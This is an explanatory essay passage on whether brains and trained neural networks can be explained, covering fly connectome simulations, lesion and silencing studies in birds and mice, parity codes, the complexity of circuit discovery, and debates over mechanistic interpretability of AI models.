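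Biologists have had a nearly complete connectome of one animal for forty years. White and colleagues (1986), in *The structure of the nervous system of the nematode* Caenorhabditis elegans, mapped the connections among a roundworm's 302 neurons. The map was very useful to people who already had a question. Martin Chalfie and colleagues, for instance, used it to find the neurons that could link the worm's touch receptors to its movements, then killed some of them with a laser to see which ones the worm needed to back away from a touch. But the map alone isn't enough to predict what the worm will do. Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of* Caenorhabditis elegans, activated neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of others. Predictions from the anatomy often failed, partly because some neurons communicate through chemicals released outside synapses.

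The map of the mouse brain is much further from complete. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The researchers had already recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare wiring with activity in the same tissue. They found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect than their positions alone would explain. This regularity describes cortical wiring in general but doesn't explain how the mouse recognises anything.

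Researchers now have a connectome of the fruit fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, and of the areas that process vision. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the wiring to predict that six types of visual neuron help the fly see shapes, and that they respond to the orientation of what it sees. He presented these as predictions for others to test. Two other groups turned the fly's wiring into working models and compared them with living flies.

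### A simulated fly brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons with the simplest model that produces pulses. Each neuron has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts, and an input g:

change in v per millisecond = (g − (v + 52)) ÷ 20

change in g per millisecond = −g ÷ 5

When a neuron fires, g jumps by 0.275 per synapse in every neuron it connects to (or by −0.275 if the firing neuron is inhibitory). The input then fades and the voltage leaks back towards rest. If the voltage reaches −45 first, the receiving neuron fires. With these numbers, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once, or if about 50 act on it a hundred times a second. The researchers left only the 0.275 free and took the other numbers from the connectome or from earlier work on flies.

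They then made the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fire. Activity spread to between 45 and 455 neurons, depending on how fast the sensors fired, and reached the motor neurons that extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, the signal reached the main motor neuron in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

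The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the feeding area. Shiu and colleagues activated each type in living flies by optogenetics, a technique that uses genes to make chosen neurons respond to light, and checked whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types and was right about ten of them. It had predicted no movement for the other 95 and was wrong about four. That is 95% accuracy, but most of the types don't move the proboscis, so predicting no movement every time would have scored 87%. The same problem affects the study's headline figure, that 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiment. Without this test, the figure is 84%. The more impressive result is that the model identified ten of the 14 types that do move the proboscis and wrongly predicted movement for only one other type.

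The simulation also made a new prediction about a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which biologists had suggested attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited feeding but didn't stop it when the sugar signal was strong, whereas bitter-sensing neurons did. Living flies behaved as predicted. Activating their Ir94e neurons reduced their response to weak sugar water but didn't stop them from responding to a strong solution. Activating their bitter-sensing neurons stopped them from responding even to the strong solution.

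Two of the model's errors involve things that the wiring diagram leaves out. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, but it did nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third, which helps to drive the movement. Shiu and colleagues suspect that in a living fly the second neuron is normally active and inhibits the third until Phantom silences it. In the model no neuron fires without input, so the second neuron was already silent. The model also failed to predict that a neuron called Usnea matters for feeding. Disabling a gene that Usnea would need to make neuropeptides, a kind of chemical signal that the model ignores, had the same effect on feeding as silencing the neuron.

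### A model of fly vision that learned to see motion

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, estimated the missing quantities by training a model of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type shared the same electrical properties, and each connection's strength was its number of synapses multiplied by a factor that depended only on the two neuron types. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million if the wiring had been unknown.

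The researchers set those numbers by training the model to estimate motion in film clips. A second, smaller network computed each estimate from the model's activity at a single instant, so it couldn't detect motion by comparing frames. The simulated neurons had to detect the motion. The training used no recordings from flies.

The researchers trained 50 such models and compared the ten best with 26 published studies of real neurons. Some visual neurons respond more strongly when light increases and others when it decreases. The models' typical response matched the known preference for all 32 neuron types for which biologists had established one. The models also correctly showed a preference for direction in T4 and T5, the fly's known motion detectors, and no such preference in the neurons that feed into them.

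The trained models even used a mechanism like the one biologists had found in T4 neurons. A T4 neuron that prefers upward motion gets fast excitation from the middle of the small part of the visual field it covers and slower inhibition from the top. A bright edge moving up reaches the middle before the top, so the neuron responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down reaches the top first, so the delayed inhibition coincides with the excitation and cancels much of it.

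Both the wiring and the training contributed to the models' predictions. With the correct wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the models still predicted which neurons prefer light and which prefer dark, but they predicted direction preferences poorly. With training but only a coarse map of which neuron types connect to which, they predicted neural activity badly. Lappalainen and colleagues compared the models with results biologists already had, which is slightly weaker evidence than Shiu and colleagues' new experiments. They also had to know that this part of the brain detects motion before they could train a model to do it, and for much of the brain, nobody knows what the training task should be.

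### How much the wiring leaves open

The 50 models had the same wiring and training task but didn't all work the same way. The T4 neurons that should prefer upward motion did so in one group of models, preferred downward motion in a second, and had no preference in a third. The groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The correct group did best, but its error was only about 1% lower than that of the group with no preference, and nobody could confidently pick the right mechanism from differences this small.

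In the upward group, two of the neurons that feed into T4 responded as they do in real flies: Mi4 preferred light and Mi9 preferred dark. In the downward group, these preferences were swapped. An experimenter who recorded only T4 in a living fly could therefore discard the wrong models and infer how Mi4 and Mi9 respond.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied the same problem more generally in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They built a "teacher" network to stand in for a brain, then trained a "student" that had the same connections but wasn't given the properties of the teacher's neurons. Even after the student learned the teacher's task, its internal activity often differed from the teacher's. When they also trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the rest usually matched too. Their theory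 can also help researchers choose which neurons to record. These results are encouraging because recording a few neurons is much easier than measuring every synapse. However, a real brain differs from any model in ways that a simulated teacher doesn't.

The result probably depends on how densely the neurons connect. Lappalainen and colleagues tried a similar exercise with networks that classify handwritten digits. When each neuron had only 10% of its possible connections, a model built from the wiring alone predicted the activity of individual neurons well, with a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation was only 0.38. Adding rough estimates of connection strengths kept the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Brains are sparsely connected, which should make their activity easier to predict from wiring.

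### Has anyone emulated a brain?

A whole-brain emulation would be a simulation accurate enough to behave as the original brain would. Shiu and his colleagues simulated nearly every neuron in the fly's central brain, but they neither showed nor claimed that their model could do everything a fly's brain does. They activated chosen sensory neurons and correctly predicted many of the effects on two behaviours, feeding and grooming the antennae. The simulated brain is inactive until someone stimulates it, treats every neuron as electrically identical, and has no hunger or other internal state.

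Giving such a model a simulated body could easily hide how little the brain was doing. The map doesn't include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a programmer would have to supply the part that turns a command to walk into movements of six legs. Repeating Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test on the whole simulated animal would be a good check. If the simulated fly still walks and feeds convincingly with scrambled connections, its behaviour comes mostly from the programmer's part. Stronger evidence for the model would be correct predictions of what living flies do in situations that nobody used to build it.

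### Why silencing a region can mislead

An intervention can show that neural activity affects behaviour, which a wiring diagram can't, but it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from one. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected a drug into zebra finches to temporarily silence a brain region called Nif. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were disrupted and resembled the babbling of young birds. When the researchers destroyed Nif in other birds, those birds started singing again two days later, and their songs were about the same as before. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the silencing alone that Nif helps to produce the song.

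To find out what happened during those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC, a region that receives excitation from Nif and sets the timing of the song. Activity in HVC collapsed immediately, then recovered over several hours. Some of the birds' first attempts to sing were badly degraded, but their songs were reliably back to normal by the second day.

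A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the neurons in HVC fire in a chain, and each needs 10 units of excitation to fire. Each gets 7 from the previous neuron and 4 from Nif, 11 in all. Without Nif it gets only 7, so the chain breaks and the song stops early. But neurons that have been too quiet tend to become more excitable. If the threshold drifts down from 10 to 6, the chain works again, with the same order and timing as before. Nif's excitation kept HVC working, but the information about the song was always in HVC. Otchy and colleagues built a more detailed model of this kind. It correctly predicted that songs would be slower and more often cut short just after the damage, though they couldn't rule out other explanations for the recovery.

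They found the same mismatch in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing a small part of the motor cortex ruined the timing. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterwards the rat performed as well as before. Neither the rats nor the birds had practised in the meantime, so they hadn't relearned the skill another way.

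Otchy and colleagues call a region permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies such information. Hu and colleagues distinguish more broadly between a part's causal relevance, which means that changing the part changes the behaviour, and its causal role, which is what the part contributes. Silencing Nif showed that it was causally relevant, but the song would have collapsed in much the same way if Nif had been specifying every note. Language models can also compensate for a removed part.

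Permanent lesions aren't necessarily the better guide. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were disrupted for weeks but eventually recovered, while some of HVC's activity stayed abnormal. A normal song therefore doesn't prove that the original mechanism is intact. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, said in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) that the finch result didn't surprise him, because the brain works on several timescales and any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

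### Silencing one side, then both

A region can also seem unimportant because another region does the same job. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion methods, gives an example from monkeys, in which an area in the frontal cortex and another in the midbrain can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying either area causes only temporary trouble with these movements, but the trouble lasts if both are destroyed.

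Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, planned a set of interventions to work out how two areas cooperate. Mice learned to wait for a moment before licking to the left or right for a reward. During the wait, neurons in the motor cortex on both sides of the brain carried information about the coming lick. There are several ways in which the two sides could be organised, and they lead to different predictions:

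| Organisation | Silence one side briefly | Silence both sides briefly | Cut the fibres between the sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side holds the plan and the other copies it | Recovers only if the silenced side is the copy | Plan lost | Only one side keeps the plan |
| The plan depends on a loop through both sides | Plan lost | Plan lost | Plan lost |
| Each side holds the plan, with no link between them | Silenced side doesn't recover | Plan lost | No change |
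| Each side holds the plan and can restore the other | Silenced side recovers | Plan lost | Each side keeps the plan |

After Li and colleagues silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned lick, but this didn't happen after they silenced both. When they cut the fibres between the two sides, each side could still maintain the plan by itself. Only the last row fits all three results. Silencing both sides has the same outcome in every row, so that experiment is useful only alongside the other two.

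Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both sides at once in many more mice and found a more complicated picture. In some animals, each side kept the plan while the other was silenced, as in the last row. In others, the right side lost the plan whenever the researchers silenced the left, but silencing the right had little effect on the left, which is closer to the first row. Most of this variation was between mice, and many cases fell between the two patterns. The mice had been using their right whiskers, which send signals to the left side of the brain. When the researchers trained another group to use their left whiskers, the right side was dominant instead. So the organisation of the same area can vary with the animal and its training.

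Combined interventions don't always give a clear answer. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports that silencing two forelimb-control areas in mice together caused a greater impairment than silencing either one alone. The two areas might normally do the same job, or other areas might quickly compensate when only one is silenced. Distinguishing between these explanations would require recording from the other areas during the silencing, as Chen and colleagues did.

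### Using wiring and interventions together

A connectome mainly adds to correlations by showing which routes between neurons are possible. In the simulated fly brain, well over 99% of the roughly 16 billion possible connections from one neuron to another don't exist. Ruling these out makes interventions much more informative, because it leaves fewer effects to estimate. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes combining the connectome with interventions to measure how strongly one neuron affects another, even when unrecorded neurons influence both. Its model predicts that the fly's brain works largely as small, independent circuits, although short paths link almost every pair of neurons. Testing this prediction requires experiments that stimulate one circuit and look for effects in the others.

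Shiu and colleagues' work on grooming shows how far a wiring diagram and precise interventions can currently go together. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Judging by these connections alone, both groups should activate it, but the simulation predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. In the simulation, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, and silencing those three lets the second group's signal through. The researchers had not yet tried this in a fly. Even if it works, it won't explain why activating the second group also makes a fly groom, since that signal must mainly take some other route.

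## Might brains and trained networks have no short explanation?

The simulated fly brain made mistakes because its builders lacked data, and further experiments could supply most of it. Some researchers think brains and large trained networks pose a problem that even complete data wouldn't solve. A system that has learned a great deal about a complicated world may have no short description, or it may have one that would take too long to find.

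### A short recipe with a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) begin *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* by pointing out that a program that defines a network and trains it to recognise objects can take fewer than 100 lines, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Students learn to understand the program, but nobody can say how the weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

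Tic-tac-toe and Go illustrate the difference. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. In Go, even 100 reasonable choices at each of 800 moves would give 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, possible games. A rule that eliminated half of them would leave 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷, and a thousand independent rules of that kind would still leave about 10¹²⁹⁹. People have long written books of advice on Go, but a player who has learned any short list of rules can still improve a lot by learning more.

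A large number of possible games doesn't by itself rule out a short explanation, and Lillicrap and Kording don't claim that it does. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With enough heaps, Nim has more possible games than Go, but its winning strategy is short. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one below another, and always leaves an even number of 1s in every column. Go seems to have no winning strategy that short, though the main evidence is that nobody has found one.

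The better argument is that people and networks learn too much unrelated information for a short explanation to cover. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so no shorter description can replace them. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object, and Lillicrap and Kording suspect they know far more than a few bytes about each. Researchers had also struggled to compress networks that classify photographs to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed versions were no easier to understand.

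This is a good argument that nobody can summarise everything a network knows, but a weaker one that nobody can explain how the network works. A telephone directory is nearly impossible to shorten, but anyone can explain how to look up a number in it. A network might likewise use one simple method to store and retrieve its facts about balloons and bicycles. But the lessons in a Go network probably depend on one another much more than directory entries do, so the network may not store them so simply.

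Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to study how brains develop and learn. Human DNA contains at most 6 billion bits, less than a tenth of a bit for each neuron in the brain, so it can't specify every connection. The rules by which genes set up a brain may therefore be much simpler than the adult brain. Researchers who map connectomes would then concentrate on the large-scale layout and recurring patterns of connection, which are probably inherited. Those who record from neurons would ask what objective and learning rule could have produced the responses they see, and those who use optogenetics would disturb the signals that drive learning.

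This research programme seems sensible, but it leaves part of the original question unanswered. Lappalainen and colleagues used one recipe for all their models of fly vision, yet knowing the recipe wasn't enough to tell which mechanism a particular model had learned.

Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that there is a useful level of description between single neurons and the learning rule. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering. But each neuron may be unique, and its connections may reflect experiences from the animal's whole life. Lillicrap and Kording make an exception for simple domains, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, and the fly's compass fits this exception too. They also accept that brains may be easier to understand than artificial networks in some ways,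 for example because they have more separate parts.

### Sixty neurons and two colours

Ozkirli and colleagues argue that an explanation can be hard to find. They imagine an animal that always lifts its right limb when it sees red and its left limb when it sees green. Its brain has 60 neurons, each either active or inactive. Researchers record all 60 on every trial but see a new pattern almost every time. There are 2⁶⁰ possible patterns, more than the seconds since the Big Bang. Ozkirli and colleagues argue that if telling red from green depends on the combination of all 60 neurons, the researchers will never find out what the patterns for red have in common.

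An example with two neurons shows how single cells could be uninformative. Suppose these four patterns occur equally often:

| Colour | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 1 | 0 |

Recording both neurons always reveals the colour, because they match for red and differ for green. Either neuron alone gives no information about it, as with the signals of an XOR gate.

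The same code works with 60 neurons if an even number of active neurons means red and an odd number means green. Mathematicians call this a parity code. If all the patterns are equally likely, a researcher who records 59 of the neurons learns nothing about the colour. The code therefore has the property Ozkirli and colleagues describe, but it is easy to work out.

Suppose the researchers guess that the animal uses parity but don't know which neurons count. With three neurons, A, B and C, let a be 1 if A counts and 0 if it doesn't, and define b and c in the same way. Write green as 1 and red as 0. Only odd and even matter, so 1 + 1 = 0. Each recording then gives an equation:

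A and B active, animal sees green: a + b = 1

B and C active, animal sees green: b + c = 1

All three active, animal sees red: a + b + c = 0

Since a + b = 1 and a + b + c = 0, c must be 1. Then b must be 0 and a must be 1, so A and C count and B doesn't. With 60 neurons there are 60 unknowns, and about 62 random recordings are enough on average to solve for them, which a laptop can do almost instantly. The researchers have to think of parity first, but after that the enormous number of possible patterns is no obstacle.

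*Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) explains that linear algebra can recover a parity rule from noise-free examples, but that the problem becomes hard enough to serve as a basis for cryptography when some answers are wrong at random. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a method for the noisy case, but its running time still grows almost exponentially with the number of inputs.

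Even so, 60 neurons are too few for noise to be a serious barrier. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the chance that a batch of 60 recordings contains no errors is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 1 in 550. A computer could solve thousands of batches and check each solution against the remaining recordings. With 1,000 neurons, the chance of an error-free batch is about 1 in 10⁴⁶, so this approach would no longer work.

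Cryptographic codes can be hard to break even without noise. Ozkirli and colleagues compare brain activity to an encrypted message, which may look different each time it is sent and which only the holder of a private key can read. But they go too far when they give Boolean functions, which turn binary inputs into a binary output, as examples of functions that nobody can learn from observations. Each output of the one-bit adder is a Boolean function, and eight observations are enough to learn it completely. Whether brain activity is as hard to read as an encrypted message depends on the code the brain uses.

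### Would a brain use a code like this?

A parity code would be unreliable for an animal. If each of the 60 neurons were in the wrong state 1% of the time, the animal would lift the wrong limb on about 35% of trials, because any odd number of errors reverses the answer. If each neuron tended to be more active for red than for green, most of these errors would cancel out.

Learning is another problem. Neurons that learn from experience to use signals from other neurons are in much the same position as a researcher looking for a pattern. If nobody can learn a code from examples, neurons can't either. Evolution might have built both the code and the means of reading it into the brain, but evolution couldn't explain how a monkey learns a rule that an experimenter has just invented.

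Ozkirli and colleagues suggest that complicated neural codes might protect animals from parasites, because circuits that are harder to identify might be harder to exploit. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* makes infected mice and rats less afraid of the smell of cats, which helps it reach the cats it needs to complete its life cycle. This protection is possible, but Ozkirli and colleagues give no example of a neural code that evolved for this reason, and *Toxoplasma* still manages to change rodents' behavior.

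They also argue that the shape of the visual system could hide information. The retina has about 126 million light-sensitive cells and the visual cortex has about 5 billion neurons, roughly 40 per cell, and all this activity ends in a simple action. But they acknowledge that spreading signals over more neurons can make categories easier to separate, as the extra neuron did in the example based on Rigotti and colleagues' work. They note that decoders recover an object's category less accurately from earlier visual areas than from later ones. Yet artificial networks learn to recognise objects from the pixels of labelled photographs, so the category isn't hidden the way an encrypted message is.

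Researchers can also change neurons' activity, not just record it. With a parity code, switching the state of any neuron included in the code would always change which limb the animal lifts, so 60 interventions would identify all the neurons that matter. Repeating each intervention would average out the noise. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message can't examine the recipient's key, but a brain's "key" would have to be somewhere in its connections and the properties of its neurons.

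None of this rules out barriers elsewhere in the brain. Ozkirli and colleagues concede that whether such barriers exist is an empirical question, and that nobody could ever know that an explanation is impossible. They add that scientists can often work around a gap. In Huntington's disease, the number of repeats of a short DNA sequence is closely related to how severe the symptoms are. This relationship is useful to doctors even though it doesn't explain how the brain produces the symptoms, which nobody fully understands.

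### How hard is it to find a circuit?

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) prove results about how much computation it takes to find various kinds of circuits in an artificial network, assuming complete access to the network.

| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The smallest set of units that can produce the behaviour alone | Intractable |
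| The smallest set of units whose ablation changes the behaviour | Intractable |
| A set of units that produces the behaviour and includes at least one unit it can't do without | Tractable |
| Units that are active for one given set of inputs but not for another | Tractable |

"Intractable" means that no method can guarantee an answer in a reasonable time for every network as networks get larger. Intractability here depends on the assumption, which nearly all computer scientists accept, that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Approximate answers aren't always easier to find. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that a related problem of understanding circuits is also hard to solve approximately.

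The smallest circuit is hard to find because even a network of 60 units has 2⁶⁰ possible sets of units. Searching every combination soon becomes impractical, even in toy networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on small networks trained to imitate two-input logic gates, where the researchers still had to restrict their search to circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. Researchers can instead remove units one at a time until the behaviour disappears, but they may miss a much smaller set elsewhere in the network.

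The easier search is for a circuit with one indispensable unit. A researcher puts the units in any order and switches off the first half. If the behaviour remains, the researcher switches off half of the rest as well. If it disappears, the researcher switches some of them back on. The researcher keeps halving the range until they find the point where switching off one more unit makes the behaviour disappear. This takes only about 20 tests in a network with a million units. The remaining circuit may contain many unnecessary units, but it can't produce the behaviour without the unit at that point.

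The proofs of intractability concern the worst case. They show that no efficient method can work on every network, but not that every efficient method would fail on the networks people train. Engineers routinely check chip designs using programs that solve large examples of a problem that is intractable in the worst case. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find, and Adolfi and colleagues say their results should not paralyse efforts to find them. However, nobody can yet describe a typical trained network precisely enough to prove that its circuits are easy to find.

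Ozkirli and colleagues argue that if finding the smallest circuit is intractable in artificial networks, it must also be intractable in the more complex human brain. This does not follow, because a large system with a helpful structure can be easier to search than a small one without it. They also cite Ramaswamy's proof that the number of experiments needed to link neural activity to behaviour grows exponentially with the complexity of the circuit. However, the proof does not establish how often real circuits are as difficult as it allows.

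People rarely need the smallest circuit. An engineer can understand an adder without proving that no smaller one exists. Proofs matter more to someone who wants a guarantee, for example that a circuit accounts for a network's behaviour on every possible input. Researchers are still pursuing such guarantees, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automatically finding circuits with provable guarantees.

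### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against mechanistic interpretability

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that mechanistic interpretability is probably aiming for something impossible. They point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while researchers want an explanation that a person can keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model.

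Their most serious objection is that a short explanation leaves out unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity may handle situations that no simple rule covers, and these are often where a system does harm. An explanation that works 99% of the time could therefore miss the cases that matter most for safety.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think interpretability research has a poor record. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the units involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When the format of the task changed slightly, those units accounted for less of the model's performance. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features meant to be interpretable. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott call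 the returns from interpretability research "roughly nonexistent" and want to reduce its funding, but not end it.

This record is a reason to expect less from the next promising method. It is much weaker evidence that networks have no explanation, because neuroscience's methods also failed on the microprocessor, which does have one.

The comparison between a terabyte and a paragraph also doesn't settle the question. No paragraph explains the microprocessor either. Engineers understand it from a much longer description, which they can read one part at a time. Researchers may also want to explain only one behaviour, such as why a model gives wrong answers to a certain kind of question. That behaviour could have a short explanation even if no short program could replace the model.

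Biologists have made great progress with explanations of this kind. They have no compact law that predicts an animal from its DNA, but they have a table of the 64 three-letter sequences in the genetic code. Most of the sequences specify an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins, and the others mark the end of a protein. For example, UCU and UCC both specify serine. The table explains a step that occurs in every cell, however complicated the animal is. Researchers might find similarly general mechanisms in trained networks, and they have already explained some small networks completely.

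An approximate explanation can also be useful. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers judging explanations only by whether they help people predict or control a network. But meeting that standard doesn't answer the objection about unusual cases, because an explanation that might help an engineer find and fix one fault can't show that no others exist.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather patterns instead of single molecules. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many units that correspond to a concept such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. This control is useful, but it doesn't explain how the model uses those patterns. Lillicrap and Kording's point about gases also applies here, since patterns in a network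 may not summarise its units as well as temperature summarises a gas. Many mechanistic interpretability researchers also study patterns across units, so their disagreement with Hendrycks and Hiscott is partly about how much detail an explanation needs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume the opposite, that trained networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. This is plausible where a network has learned a regularity in the world, since it could hardly handle new cases by looking up old ones, but much less plausible for the facts about balloons. A large model probably contains both, and nobody knows in what proportion.

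### Could a theory of learning help?

Lillicrap and Kording say that people undeniably understand the code that trains a network. But someone can understand every line of a program and still have little idea what it will produce. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that engineers discovered their training methods largely by trial and error, and that no unified theory explains why the methods work so well.

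Simon and colleagues argue that a theory they call learning mechanics is emerging. They point out that every part of the learning process can be inspected, so the obstacle is complexity and not lack of access. Some simplified networks already have exact mathematical solutions. Others become easier to analyse when researchers treat them as infinitely wide or deep. Researchers have also found simple empirical laws, such as the scaling laws that relate a network's average error to its size and the amount of data and computing power used in training.

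This theory could supply the intermediate level of description that Lillicrap and Kording doubted was possible, though more for the learning process than for the finished network. Simon and colleagues want it to cover a network's training, internal representations and final weights, but mainly through averages and other summary statistics. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Physics can explain why all large animals need thick legs, for example, without any facts about a particular elephant. Simon and colleagues expect each field to help the other.

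A theory of this kind might predict which features most networks will learn from certain data, so researchers would know what to look for. It would help less with the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. Two networks can have the same average error but fail on different inputs, so researchers would still have to examine or test a particular network to find out where it fails.

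## Is a network that people built easier to explain than a brain?

In 2023, researchers still couldn't fully see how AI systems reason, although it seems reasonable to expect the makers of a network to be able to explain it. A company that trains a language model stores every weight on its own computers, and it can run the model on any text, stop it partway, copy it, change it and start again. Neuroscientists can do almost none of this with a brain. That year, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrongly told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem, and it later told the UK Parliament the same. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, describes the reaction. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine learning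 researcher should have known that the claim was false, and a partner at the firm later acknowledged that it wasn't true.

A more modest version of the argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that complete access to a network should make it easier to explain than a brain, even if nobody has fully explained a large network.

### What complete access offers

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out this version in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He says he knows little about neuroscience but is struck by how much easier his own job is than a neuroscientist's.

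Researchers can record every unit in a network while it responds to millions of images. The recordings have no noise, and anyone who needs more data can return to the same units, which won't have changed. Researchers also have the weights, which even a perfect connectome leaves out. Olah thinks people can literally read algorithms off the weights if they are willing to look.

Researchers can also intervene on networks exactly. They have removed trees from computer-generated pictures by ablating particular units, and stopped a game-playing program from detecting one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. In Olah's most impressive example, Cammarata and colleagues rewrote a large part of an image-recognition network from scratch and spliced their version into the original. This comes close to passing Jonas and Kording's replacement test. It is more convincing than substituting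 a memory chip that stores a truth table, because the researchers had to write the replacement from their account of how the original worked.

Different researchers can also study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know that unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, detects cars. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron can't pass it on to a colleague, and usually soon loses access to it.

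Olah's other two advantages work best for networks that process images. Such a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so the early layers of InceptionV1 contain only about 1,000 distinct units, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. Researchers can also start with an image of random noise and adjust it until a unit responds strongly. If the result is a whole dog's head, the unit probably detects heads, and if it is only an ear, the unit probably detects ears. This is hard to tell from photographs, because dogs' ears nearly always appear in them together with heads.

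These are strong advantages, but Jonas and Kording had most of them with the microprocessor they studied, and their analyses still didn't find the adder. Access to a system lets researchers test any idea they have about it, but helps them much less to find the right one.

### Two senses of "built"

Yudkowsky and Soares compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. They say its engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant, because they wouldn't have added a part without knowing what it did. The engineers could also have predicted, with some confidence, how changing a number would change the program's play.

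The engineers of a language model choose the number of layers, the arithmetic each layer performs, the training text and the rule for adjusting the weights, but they don't choose the weights themselves. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes such systems as grown more than built. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that a model learns its own strategies during training and that these "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". So designing the architecture and the training procedure doesn't enable people to explain the network the way Deep Blue's engineers can explain their program.

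Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's architecture to a computer and its weights to a compiled program. Compiling turns source code into machine instructions and usually discards the helpful names and comments, though people can still work out what the program does, with effort. The comparison explains well why a complete file of weights isn't an explanation, but it may be too hopeful, because a compiled program has an original that a person organised and understood, which a reverse engineer can recover, and a trained network does not. Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) avoids this problem by likening training to an alien form of evolution and interpretability researchers to the first anatomists.

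Because they designed the architecture, a network's makers still have a complete list of the ways its parts can affect one another, which neuroscientists lack for the brain. The simulated fly brain left out the chemical signals of a neuron called Usnea. A language model can't have an unlisted kind of signal like this, because its units affect one another only through operations that somebody wrote down. Anything it does must therefore come from those operations and the weights.

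### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known attempt to make full use of this access involves a small network that does modular addition, in which the count starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number. On a clock that number is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

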